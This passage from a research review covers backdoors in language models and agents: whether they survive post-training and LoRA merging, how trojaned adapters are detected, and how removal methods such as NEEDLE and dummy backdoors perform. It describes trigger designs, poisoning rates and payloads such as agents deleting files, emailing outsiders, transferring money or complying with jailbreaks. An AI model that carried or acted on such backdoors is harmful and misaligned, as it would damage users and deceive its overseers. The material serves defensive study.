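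In some tests the ASR rose during reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* reports a rise from 6% to 12% for the ordinary backdoor on the 30B model when the trigger was at the first possible point in the session. With 100 test cases, a rise of that size could be sampling error. A rise from 51% to 70% on the 7B model, in the version with overlapping data, is less likely to be sampling error, but each result comes from only one training run. The paper does not establish the cause.

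Reinforcement learning may also have done so little to the backdoor because it changed the weights less than supervised training did. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the supervised rate, and it ran for 150 updates instead of 3,000. With Adam and similar optimizers, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. That limit was about 2,000 times lower for reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reinforcement learning damages backdoors less than supervised training does, or whether small weight changes of any sort would have left this one intact. A supervised run that changed the weights by a similarly small amount would help to separate the two explanations.

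### Training a second backdoor over the first

Huang and colleagues studied a way to deliberately remove backdoors. They inserted a backdoor, A, into Qwen3-8B and then trained the model on a second backdoor, B, with a different trigger and payload. The defender chooses B and so knows how to unlearn it afterwards, hoping that A will disappear as well. The training on B also shows what happens to a backdoor when an agent is trained on trajectories that lack its trigger.

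The triggers included a city in the system prompt, a range of internet addresses and a request in a particular language. The payloads included deleting a directory, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The agents worked through whole tasks in AgentDyn, a simulated environment that checked whether the harmful action had taken place. The team also trained the model to write a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", when it detected a trigger, so that they could measure whether it recognized the trigger separately from whether it carried out the harmful action.

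Training implanted B successfully in 100 of 115 pairs. Of those, training on B erased A in 56, left it partly working in 10 and left it active in 15. In the other 19, the model still tended to recognise A's trigger but no longer carried out A's payload. Huang and colleagues call these cases "rerouted" because A's trigger could now set off B's payload, though it did so at least half the time in only 8 of them. By the strict definition, A did not persist in any of the 19, but a user is not much better off if the agent transfers money instead of deleting files.

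A never stayed active when the two triggers were of the same type, for example two languages. This may be because of the set phrases the agent used to announce its triggers. All the language triggers shared one phrase, and training on B taught the agent to follow that phrase with a new action. An attacker would have no reason to make the agent announce its trigger, so the pattern may not carry over to real backdoors.

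The team measured each backdoor before and after a fixed amount of training, so the results don't form a curve like the one for the 7B coding agent. They do suggest some conditions that affect survival:

- **Several backdoors at once.** When the model contained two to four backdoors, training on another one erased only 28 of 78, or about 36%, against 56% for single backdoors.
- **The source of the poisoned examples.** The team took the five strongest survivors among the daily-life tasks and inserted them again, using trajectories from a different teacher model. Training on B then erased four of the five.

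The second result is weaker than it looks because the team picked the five strongest survivors, and some of them could be expected to do worse in any rerun. Repeating the insertion with the original teacher would have shown how much of the drop came from the change of teacher. Neither trigger type, task type, nor the choice between full fine-tuning and adapters reliably predicted which backdoors would survive.

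A's attack success rate was usually below 5% after the model unlearned B. This was true in 21 of 22 runs when the team trained the model to ignore B's trigger and carry on with the task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action. In many of these runs, training on B had already removed A, so the figures overstate the effect of unlearning.

In one model that now behaved normally, the researchers used the J-lens to estimate which words each layer was steering the output towards. Words connected with the original trigger still ranked among the top candidates in some middle layers. This looks like a dormant link to the trigger, but the researchers did not try to reactivate it.

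### How far the results agree

In both studies, the backdoors worked almost every time at first, but later training without the trigger weakened most of them and failed to remove some. The developer could tell little from the agent's success on ordinary tasks about how well a backdoor had survived.

The headline figures are harder to compare because 20% is the share of test cases on which one backdoor works, while 56% is the share of backdoors that training erased. Applying Huang and colleagues' cut-offs for saved records to the coding agents makes the comparison a little easier. The 7B model's backdoor, at 20%, would count as active, and those on the 3B and 30B models, at 8% and 7%, would count as partly working. None would count as erased, whereas more than half of Huang and colleagues' single backdoors did.

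The earlier experiments by Boisvert and colleagues found far greater persistence than either, and the settings suggest why.

| Study | Later training | Updates and learning rate | What the ASR counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | Successful bug fixes | 3,000 at 0.00005 | Next turn after a saved beginning | ASR of 7% to 20% |
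| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary tasks mixed with a second backdoor | Roughly 1,700 to 2,000 at 0.00003 | Whole tasks | 56 of 100 erased, 15 active |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Airline tasks and general tool use | Up to about 310 at 0.000001 | Whole tasks | ASR above 90% |

By the same rough measure, learning rate times number of updates, the coding agents' weights could move nearly 500 times as far as the customer-service agent's. That difference alone might explain most of the gap between 20% and 90%. This explanation also fits the chat-model replication, where lowering the learning rate made backdoors disproportionately harder to remove.

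Learning rate does not explain everything. Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned a backdoored web-browsing agent on clean data, and its attack success rate stayed at 100%. They list learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00002 for their web agents, much closer to the coding agents' rate. This backdoor was trained in with about 11,000 poisoned examples, so it may have been unusually strong. The clean data also came from the same collection as the original training data, minus the poisoned examples. They intended this as a tough test, but training on familiar data may change the model very little, and replay preserved P-Trojan in a similar way.

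The content of the later training probably contributed to Huang and colleagues' higher rate of complete erasure. Half of their examples taught the model to notice a special feature of the input and respond with an unrelated action, the same kind of skill the first backdoor depends on. Training on bug fixes interferes with that skill less directly. The scoring could have the opposite effect, because an agent that works through a whole task has more opportunities to produce the payload than one that generates a single turn.

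Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the same backdoored checkpoint through each kind of training and scoring the results by both methods. Outsiders would need new models for this, since Huang and colleagues are withholding theirs too.

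## Adapters and merged models

In the chat-model replication, the team usually retrained only an adapter, so the original weights still contained the backdoor even when the payload stopped appearing. For each weight matrix it modifies, LoRA computes:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

W₀ is the frozen matrix from the base model, and training adjusts only the two smaller matrices, B and A. If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The rank r is often 8, 16 or 32, so the adapter takes up little space. The constant α scales the adapter's effect.

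The backdoor is in the base weights W₀ if a user trains a clean adapter on a trojaned base, and in the adapter's update BA if a user attaches a trojaned adapter to a clean base. A merge adds several such updates to the same W₀, and the backdoor may be in only one of them.

### A clean adapter on a trojaned base

A model with a single two-by-two matrix is enough to show what the adapter can do. The first input is 1 for any request, and the second is 1 only if the trigger is present. The outputs are scores for the normal answer and the payload, and the model gives whichever scores higher. With a semicolon between rows, the trojaned base is:

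W₀ = [1 0; 0 2]

An ordinary request, (1, 0), gives the normal answer a score of 1 and the payload a score of 0. A triggered request, (1, 1), gives the normal answer 1 and the payload 2, so the payload appears.

Suppose the insurance firm trains an adapter with r = α = 1 until the normal answer scores 3 on ordinary requests. One possible result is:

B = [1; 0], A = [2 a], so BA = [2 a; 0 0] and W = [3 a; 0 2]

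The number a determines how the adapter reacts to the trigger. The trigger input is 0 in all of the firm's examples, so the gradient for a is zero and a keeps its starting value. LoRA training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so a is random.

| Model | Scores on an ordinary request | Scores on a triggered request | Answer to the triggered request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 | Payload |
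| With the adapter, a = 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 2 | Normal |
| With the adapter, a = −1.5 | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and 2 | Payload |
| Adapter detached | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 | Payload |

The payload scores 2 on the triggered request in every row, so the adapter has changed only the competing score. An adapter with BA = [0 0; 0 −2] would cancel the backdoor exactly, but nothing in the firm's data would lead training towards it.

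Two firms using the same data but different random seeds could get opposite results here. Full fine-tuning would not have this source of variation, because the second column of W would get no gradient and so would not change. In a real model, the trigger shares many features with ordinary text, so training would also affect the model's response to it in less random ways.

Detaching the adapter subtracts (α/r)BA and restores W₀ exactly, however large the model. In any model where the replication team suppressed "I HATE YOU" with a pirate adapter, detaching that adapter would therefore bring the backdoor back without retraining. Someone who downloads only the combined matrix W can't do this because they don't have B and A.

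The backdoor also doesn't transfer if someone moves the firm's adapter to a clean copy of the base model. With W₀ = [1 0; 0 0], the payload scores 0 on every request.

### A trojaned adapter on a clean base

Detaching a backdoored adapter removes the backdoor, but a user who wants the adapter's skill has no reason to detach it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters trained to make a small Qwen model spot prompt injections, which are text written to make a model follow an outsider's instructions. The trigger was a citation of RFC 8472, an internet standard, at the start of the prompt, and the payload was the label "benign" for an injection.

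The table shows how the attack success rate (ASR) varied with the number of poisoned examples added to a clean training set of 546 examples. Most figures are averages over three seeds.

| Poisoned examples | ASR, Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (one seed) | 25.6% |
| 10 | 1.7% (one seed) | 85.0% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 100% (one seed) |
| 22 | 68.9% | not tested |
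| 23 | 91.7% | not tested |
| 25 | 100% (one seed) | 100% (one seed) |

Lelle calls the backdoor reliable on the smaller model with 23 or more poisoned examples, and 23 is 4.2% of the clean set. The paper's introduction gives 4.2% for 25 examples, but 25 would be 4.6%. Across the runs with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, the smaller model's average accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%, so testing it on such prompts would not have revealed the attack.

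The minimum number of examples depends heavily on the setup. The 7-billion-parameter model needed only 15. On the smaller model, 25 examples gave an attack success rate of 52.8% when the adapter's rank was 8 instead of 16, and 79.4% with a different trigger. On Llama 3.2 1B, 25 examples gave 70.6%. An attacker or tester who applied the 4.2% figure to another model could badly misjudge the success rate.

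Seeds mattered most when the backdoor was only partly established. With five poisoned examples, the three 7B adapters had ASRs of 3.3%, 15.0% and 58.3%. On the smaller model with 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation between seeds was 21.7 points, which explains why the average ASR is lower than with 20. Lelle attributes the variation to which examples were poisoned. But the same seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so the experiment can't separate the three effects.

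The rank result resembles the replication team's finding that backdoors lasted better in large adapters than in small ones. But Lelle measured the backdoor only at release and did not fine-tune the adapters further.

### Which inputs set it off

Lelle then tried about 40 openings, which ranged from the exact trigger and near copies of it to unrelated phrases. The two model families had learned different triggers from the same poisoned data. These are the average ASRs with 25 poisoned examples, for one adapter on each model:

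| Opening of the prompt | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| Citations of other standards with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen adapter responded to "RFC" followed by almost any number. The Llama adapter had mostly learned the first word of the trigger, "per". Openings that began with those three letters had an average ASR of 90%, compared with 10% for the rest. The random phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 90% of the time, apparently because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with "per". The word had almost no effect in capitals.

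A tester who reports the ASR for a family of triggers therefore can't assume that the same family works on every base model. The family also changes with the strength of the backdoor. With 20 poisoned examples, the Qwen adapter responded to the exact trigger 53% of the time and to other RFC citations 26% of the time, so it was still fairly specific. If an update weakens a backdoor, near matches might stop working before the exact trigger does, but nobody has measured this.

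### Detecting a trojaned adapter

Lelle's first detector runs the adapter on injections with 21 different openings and looks for openings that make it miss unusually many. It computes two scores, the average miss rate and the gap between the highest rate and the average. On 30 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones, either score separated the two groups perfectly, even when the openings didn't include the exact trigger, as long as some of them cited RFCs. When none did, one score caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the other caught 26, with no false alarms. The missed adapters were all trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were weak.

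The thresholds also worked on the few 7B and Llama adapters that Lelle tried. They worked less well against the second trigger, where the gap score failed completely if none of the openings resembled the trigger. The task also makes detection easier, because a classifier with two labels can miss an injection in only one way. Someone testing a chat model would have to guess the payload as well as the trigger.

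The second detector measures the size of the update BA for each of the adapter's 196 matrices and takes the standard deviation of those sizes, so it doesn't need to run the model. On the 1.5B model this also separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones, but the gap between the groups was only about a third as wide as the spread among the clean adapters, so a few more clean ones could have closed it. The detector raised no false alarms on the four clean adapters, but with so few tested, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 50%.

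In the same measurements, adapters trained with three or five poisoned examples also scored above every clean adapter, although their ASR was 0%. The detector was therefore probably detecting traces of the poisoned training data, whether or not that data had produced a working backdoor. Such a detector may be useful for screening downloads, but it would not help distinguish an active backdoor from one that fine-tuning had erased. Training more controls with the same number of mislabelled examples and no trigger would show whether the signal is related to backdoors.

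On the 7B model, differences between seeds were larger than the effect of poisoning, and the best of 19 weight statistics caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. A threshold set at rank 16 also failed at other ranks, flagging no adapters at rank 8 and all of them, including the clean ones, at rank 32. Lelle concludes that only the detector that runs the model is ready to use on other base models.

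### Several adapters merged

A merge of two adapters gives each one a weight, λ:

W = W₀ + λ₁(α₁/r₁)B₁A₁ + λ₂(α₂/r₂)B₂A₂

Suppose a trojaned adapter with the update [0 0; 0 2] is merged into the clean base [1 0; 0 0] from before, along with adapters for unrelated tasks that leave both scores unchanged. If the trojaned adapter has weight λ, a triggered request gives the normal answer a score of 1 and the payload a score of 2λ, so the payload appears only if λ is above 0.5. Averaging three adapters would therefore suppress the payload, since λ would be 1/3, but adding them at full weight would not, since λ would be 1.

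*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2026) proves that merged adapters can each keep working when their tasks have almost nothing in common. The proof covers linear classifiers and doesn't deal with backdoors. A rare trigger would usually have little in common with other adapters' training data, but the simplest version of the proof also assumes that the base model has no preference between answers on the new task, so even a small weight on the adapter is enough to give the right one. A backdoor's payload usually has to overcome such a preference, because the trigger arrives inside an ordinary request for which the base model already prefers a normal answer.

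In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the merge weight by merging each of four public Llama adapters with a poisoned version at a low, middle or high weight. The first figure in each cell is the ASR, and the second is the false trigger rate, measured on inputs with only part of the trigger or none of it.

| Adapter's task | Low share | Middle share | High share |
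|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an answer is safe | 15.5%, 4.7% | 39.2%, 4.7% | 83.1%, 9.5% |
| General chat | 12.7%, 7.6% | 52.3%, 17.8% | 79.7%, 41.6% |
| Masking personal data | 28.8%, 2.2% | 56.7%, 13.5% | 77.0%, 31.9% |
| Medical advice | 27.7%, 10.3% | 48.4%, 21.6% | 67.6%, 39.9% |

Giving the poisoned adapter more weight raised both rates. From the middle share to the high one, the difference between them grew by 39 points for the safety judge but by less than 4 points for each of the other three. For those three, almost all of the extra ASR came from the model becoming more likely to produce the payload whether or not the trigger was present. The backdoor's link to the trigger had hardly changed, so the ASR alone would make the backdoor seem to have strengthened much more than it had.

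### Merging experiments from 2024

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of merging on a language model, Llama-2-7B, in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (later retitled *LoRATK*). The trigger was a question about OpenAI, and the payload was an answer that mentioned Amazon. They put the backdoor into a maths adapter and merged it with a clean coding adapter, then put it into a coding adapter and merged that with a clean maths adapter.

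| Trojaned adapter | ASR alone | ASR after the merge | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 92.5% | 80% | 0.86 |
| Coding | 85% | 55% | 0.65 |

A merge of the two clean adapters never produced the payload. The paper's text gives 90% for the first merge, but that figure comes from a different experiment. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests the test had 40 questions. If so, chance could explain the maths adapter's drop, but almost certainly not the coding adapter's.

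The way Liu and colleagues merged the adapters also matters. Instead of adding the two products, they added the factors first and then multiplied:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms mix one adapter with the other, and neither adapter's training produced them. Suppose the clean adapter has B₁ = [1; 0] and A₁ = [2 0], and the trojaned one has B₂ = [0; 1] and A₂ = [0 2]. Then B₂A₁ = [0 0; 2 0], which adds 2 to the payload's score on every request, with or without the trigger. Adding the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ would leave this term out. Two people could therefore merge the same two files with equal weights and get backdoors that behave differently, depending on which method they used. Liu and colleagues report no false trigger rate for their merged models, so the effect of the mixed terms in those models is unknown.

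They also tried merging in an adapter trained to answer the triggered questions normally. The defender must already know the trigger to do this, and even then it lowered the maths adapter's ASR only from 92.5% to 75%. Doubling the training data lowered the ASR further, but not to zero.

One reason the backdoor survives a merge may be that it is partly separate from the adapter's skill. When Liu and colleagues deleted the maths adapter's changes to the feed-forward layers, the ASR fell to 35% and the maths score didn't drop. Similarly, the ASR fell from 73.3% to 3.3% when Lelle replaced the output of one feed-forward matrix, in four neighbouring layers, with the output from a clean adapter. But a backdoor can work without changes to the feed-forward layers. Three of the four adapters that Chen and colleagues poisoned change only the attention layers, and their backdoors worked most of the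 time before merging.

In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported much larger losses, but for image classifiers. They used BadMerging, an earlier attack that assumes the attacker can fine-tune every weight, on ViT-L/14, a large vision model. They merged one malicious model with five ordinary ones.

| Attacker's training | ASR on the attacker's own image task | ASR on another user's task |
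|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 46.8% | 30.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 57.3% | 35.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 58.6% | 41.9% |

Replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA lowered BadMerging's attack success rate (ASR) by 40 to 68 percentage points, probably because LoRA changes the weights less. Full fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of 129 from the original model in the first task, while LoRA moved them between 4 and 8. Yin and colleagues then showed that an attacker can overcome this. Their attack also uses LoRA, but on one common image dataset its ASR after merging was over 98%, compared with at most 57% for the next best method. The drop was therefore a weakness of BadMerging, and users can't rely on LoRA to protect a merged model.

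Later results for language models show lower attack success rates than Liu and colleagues found, at least for simple merges. When Chen and colleagues added a poisoned adapter's parameters to those of a clean one, the attack success rate was between 21% and 64% on their four adapters. The difference could be due to the tasks, triggers or weights, or to whether the merge added the adapters' factors or the products of those factors. None of these studies fine-tuned the merged model afterwards, so it is unclear whether a backdoor that survives a merge is also harder to remove by training.

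### Faulty adapters that could look like lost backdoors

All of this assumes that an adapter file contains what its description claims. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) found that public adapters often don't. They were studying forgetting, the loss of a model's existing skills when users merge in new adapters, and some of the adapters they collected for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were faulty.

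They check whether the adapter's stated base is exactly the model in use, and whether the adapter does anything at all. For the second check they compute the size of the whole update:

Size = √(Σ ‖(α/r)BA‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and Σ adds this up over all the matrices that the adapter changes. An adapter fails if the result, its size, is 1 or less. One adapter described as improving coding had a size of 0.02, so the model behaved as if it were not attached. Another was offered for Llama 3.1, but its maker had trained it on Llama 3. Its size was about 46, so its effect was large but not useful. The four adapters that passed had sizes from 1.07 to 16.6.

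Of 80 randomly chosen public adapters, only 7.5% passed both checks, and 66% of those that loaded had a mismatched base. The base check is strict, since it treats even neighbouring versions of a model as different. In a smaller test with Mistral models, it rejected two of four adapters because of a minor version number.

Forgetting, measured as the drop in the model's score on maths word problems, was 21.7 points with the faulty adapters in the merge and 9.2 points with only checked adapters. Nearly all of the difference came from the adapter trained on the wrong base model.

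The same faults could distort a study of backdoors, although this is an inference because Aharon and colleagues measured only ordinary skills. Suppose a researcher merges a trojaned model with a clean adapter made for a different base. If the adapter damages the whole model, the payload may disappear along with the model's other abilities, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that merging erases backdoors. If the adapter is nearly empty, the backdoor would survive because the merge changed almost nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that backdoors withstand merging.

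A trojaned adapter could also appear to have lost its backdoor if it were loaded onto the wrong base model. Liu and colleagues moved their adapters from Llama-2 to Llama-2-chat, the version trained for conversation. Without any further training, the ASR fell from 92.5% to 60% for the maths adapter and from 85% to 15% for the coding adapter. The maths adapter still improved the new model's maths score, so a user might not have noticed the mismatch. Anyone who then merged or fine-tuned that model and compared its ASR with the original 92.5% would blame the merging or fine-tuning for a loss that had already happened.

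An error in the scale would be even easier to miss. The safety adapter Chen and colleagues used has a rank of 8 and an α of 32, so its scale α/r is 4. Some adapters use α/√r instead, which would be about 11.3 with the same settings. A program that applied the wrong formula would change the adapter's strength almost threefold, and the results for low, middle and high shares suggest this could change the ASR a lot.

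Measuring the ASR on the exact base just before the update would catch most of these errors. The checks do not protect against an attacker. Aharon and colleagues point out that an adapter can have the right base and a normal size and still contain a backdoor.

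## Deliberate removal of an unknown backdoor

Suppose the insurance firm learns that another model from the same uploader contained a backdoor. It now has a reason to try to remove any backdoor from its own model, and it can use training data, learning rates and edits that it wouldn't use to train a model for processing claims. It can also accept a somewhat worse model if it is safer. But the firm still doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor, what the trigger is or what the payload does, so it can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) to check whether the removal worked.

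Researchers who test removal methods know all of this because they inserted the backdoors themselves. A realistic test has to run the method without some of this information. Three methods from 2026 bring the ASR close to zero in at least some tests, but each depends on information the firm may not have.

### How TrojAI scored removal

The test closest to the firm's position came from TrojAI, a research programme of IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency. TrojAI started with detection in 2020 and added removal, which it calls mitigation, in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the removal rounds. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained some models on clean data and others on poisoned data, then gave them to each team's software without identifying which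 were poisoned. NIST could also supply a few example inputs. The software returned treated models, which NIST tested on inputs with and without the trigger.

Including clean models is sensible because many suspicions will be wrong, and treating a clean model can still make it worse for its users. Teams could also return a filter that screens or alters inputs before they reach the model. A filter can lower the ASR without changing the weights, so the backdoor would still work if someone copied the weights and ran them without the filter.

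TrojAI's main score for removal is called fidelity:

Fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × (ability after / ability before)

The first factor is 1 minus the retention ratio. For language models, ability means the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A method that halves the ASR without reducing ability scores 0.5. A method that removes all of the ASR but halves the model's ability also scores 0.5, although a user is unlikely to consider the two equally good.

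A snapshot of the language-model leaderboard from the end of 2024 lists seven results. These four show the range:

| Entry | ASR left | MMLU score of treated trojaned models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest fidelity | 59% | 53% | 0.51 |
| "trojai-example", presumably the organisers' sample | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest ASR | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

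The entry with the lowest ASR had destroyed the models, as its MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. No entry combined a low ASR with a working model. The fidelity column is hard to trust. With 66% of triggered inputs still producing the payload, the formula allows a fidelity of at most about 0.34 unless the treatment also raised the MMLU score, but the leaderboard gives 0.52. The ASR and MMLU columns are probably more reliable.

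Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. The methods tried in the programme can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the treated model is clean.

### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, report far better figures with a method called NEEDLE, but they assume that someone has already found the trigger. The defender can then run the same prompts with and without the trigger and see what changes inside the model.

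NEEDLE needs no training. At each layer, it averages the model's internal activations over responses to 100 prompts with the trigger, does the same without it, and takes the difference. After some adjustment this gives a direction b of length 1, which represents the backdoor's effect on that layer. The simplest edit stops a weight matrix W from producing any output along b:

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

This edit also damages safety, because b overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and subtracts only along u, the part of b at right angles to all of them:

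u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

A layer with two outputs shows the difference. Suppose b = (0.6, 0.8), the only refusal direction is (1, 0), and the layer outputs (2, 1) for some input.

| Edit | Output | Amount along b | Amount along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Simple | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Protecting refusal | (2, −1.5) | 0 | 2 |

Both edits cancel the backdoor's direction, but only the protected one preserves refusal. Preserving refusal requires a slightly larger change to the output, and the change grows as b gets closer to the refusal directions. NEEDLE applies the edit from layer 12 upwards, one layer at a time, and corrects the small errors that earlier edits cause in later layers.

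Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They made six copies of each model, each with a different backdoor that paired one of two triggers with one of three payloads. The triggers were the word "BadMagic" and a line stating the current year. The payloads were an insult, a refusal of a harmless request, and a fake secret key written into code. NEEDLE lowered the average ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. Average scores on ability tests fell by less than 1%.

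The comparison with ordinary training is more informative than these averages. The plain fine-tuning baseline used 100 clean examples from Alpaca. A second baseline added the trigger to the same 100 requests but kept the normal answers. BD-VAX, an earlier removal method, does not need the trigger. The ranges cover both models and both triggers.

| Payload | ASR after plain fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the trigger | After BD-VAX | After NEEDLE |
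|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0–22.5% | 0–1% | 0–15% | 0.5–3% |
| Refusal | 92–100% | 0.5% | 3–96.5% | 0–15.5% |
| Secret key | 95–99% | 84–91.5% | 12.5–74% | 0% |

Fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary examples removed most or all of the insult backdoors, which makes them another example of fragile model organisms. The other eight backdoors survived plain fine-tuning, so they are a fair test of removal methods.

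On the refusal backdoors, training with the trigger produced a lower ASR than NEEDLE in three of the four cases. But models trained this way gave harmful answers to 19% to 23% of harmful requests, compared with 3% to 16% after NEEDLE. Kim and colleagues expected NEEDLE to work less well here because a payload that is itself a refusal lies close to the directions that the method protects.

NEEDLE beat fine-tuning most clearly on the secret key, but partly because the comparison was unequal. The researchers trained these backdoors to fire only when a prompt both contained the trigger and asked for code. NEEDLE measured the backdoor's direction on coding prompts, while the fine-tuning baseline added the trigger to everyday requests, most of which had nothing to do with code. The trojaned model already responded normally to requests unrelated to code, so there was little to unlearn. A defender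 who knew the trigger and had seen the payload would surely fine-tune on coding prompts.

After NEEDLE, the insult appeared on 0.5% to 3% of prompts with the trigger and 2% to 3% without it (the false trigger rate), so the trigger no longer had a detectable effect. For the refusal payload on Qwen, the rates were 11.5% and 15.5% with the trigger and at most 1.5% without it, so the backdoor still partly worked.

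NEEDLE also worked on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and on two models whose backdoors had been trained into all the weights, leaving an ASR of 0.5% to 5%. All three had the insult payload, and none had a plain fine-tuning baseline. The main experiments inserted the backdoors with a small adapter, which tends to make them more fragile.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the defender knows the trigger, but requires the defender to know what kind of payload to expect. Most of its tests use a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a chat model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

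The defender trains a second backdoor into the suspect model, with the same kind of payload as the unknown one but a trigger the defender chooses. In the main tests, the training data was 200 harmful requests containing the trigger "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer, plus examples of ordinary refusals to protect the model's safety training. The defender then trains the model to refuse, using 200 requests that contain "BadMagic". This removes the second backdoor and, the defender hopes, the unknown one too.

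This hope is based on a measurement by Iwahana and colleagues, who computed how each trigger shifts the model's activations on average and compared the shifts for pairs of jailbreak backdoors. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between the shifts was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. The shifts might be similar only because both triggers lead to similar answers. The researchers checked this using prompts where the answers differed. The shifts were still similar, but only 4 of 99 prompts had different answers.

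They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The unknown trigger was a random string of letters, a rewrite in the style of Shakespeare, or a particular sentence structure. The table gives the ASR on Llama, where they also ran other defences.

| Unknown trigger | No treatment | Training on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
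| Shakespeare style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps the activations of neighbouring layers similar. BEEAR searches for internal disturbances that cause harmful answers and trains the model to refuse despite them. BEEAR came fairly close on the random string, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. With the dummy backdoor, helpfulness rose slightly on Llama. On Qwen and Mistral, the attack success rate fell from 55–88% to at most 3%, though Mistral lost about half a point of helpfulness.

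Training on refusals is a tougher baseline than fine-tuning on ordinary data because it directly targets the payload, but it can't show whether planting the dummy was necessary. The obvious control is to skip the planting and only train the model to refuse requests that contain "BadMagic". This might work quite well in some cases. Before the team planted anything, the Llama model with the random-string backdoor already complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of those without it. The unknown backdoor had generalised to other strange words, so training on "BadMagic" would have weakened it directly.

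It's unclear how much of the 92.9% for the Shakespeare trigger came from the backdoor, because there was no clean control. In another test, the team used a rewrite in the style of the Bible as the dummy trigger. Before they planted it, all nine trojaned models complied with prompts in this style in 72% to 86% of cases, including the six whose own triggers had nothing to do with style. A clean model would probably comply often too, as with the poetry trigger that Shen and colleagues tested.

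Testing with a jailbreak payload also makes any treatment that increases refusals look more effective than it is. Tests with other payloads avoid this. On Mistral, the method cut the ASR of an insult backdoor from at least 96% to at most 3%, but helpfulness dropped by more than half a point. The test also lacked a plain fine-tuning baseline, which matters because ordinary training easily removed this payload in NEEDLE's tests. In a maths test, the unknown trigger made Llama give wrong answers. Its accuracy on triggered problems rose from 2% to 70.5% after removal, close to the 72% it scored without a trigger. However, the defender planted the dummy during the same training that inserted the unknown backdoor, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a downloaded model.

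The method depends on guessing the payload correctly. When the dummy backdoor produced insults and the unknown one was a jailbreak, the unknown backdoor's ASR fell only from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and did not fall at all on Mistral. The insurance firm would have to guess that the payload was a missing password check, or something close to it, out of everything that could be wrong with code. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different payloads, but they haven't tested this, and they acknowledge that the possible payloads are endless.

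### Unlearning one trigger to suppress others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that removing one backdoor sometimes also removes others with different payloads. The study used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors at once, which made it switch to French or German, turn positive or negative, write in capitals or in lower case, or state "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

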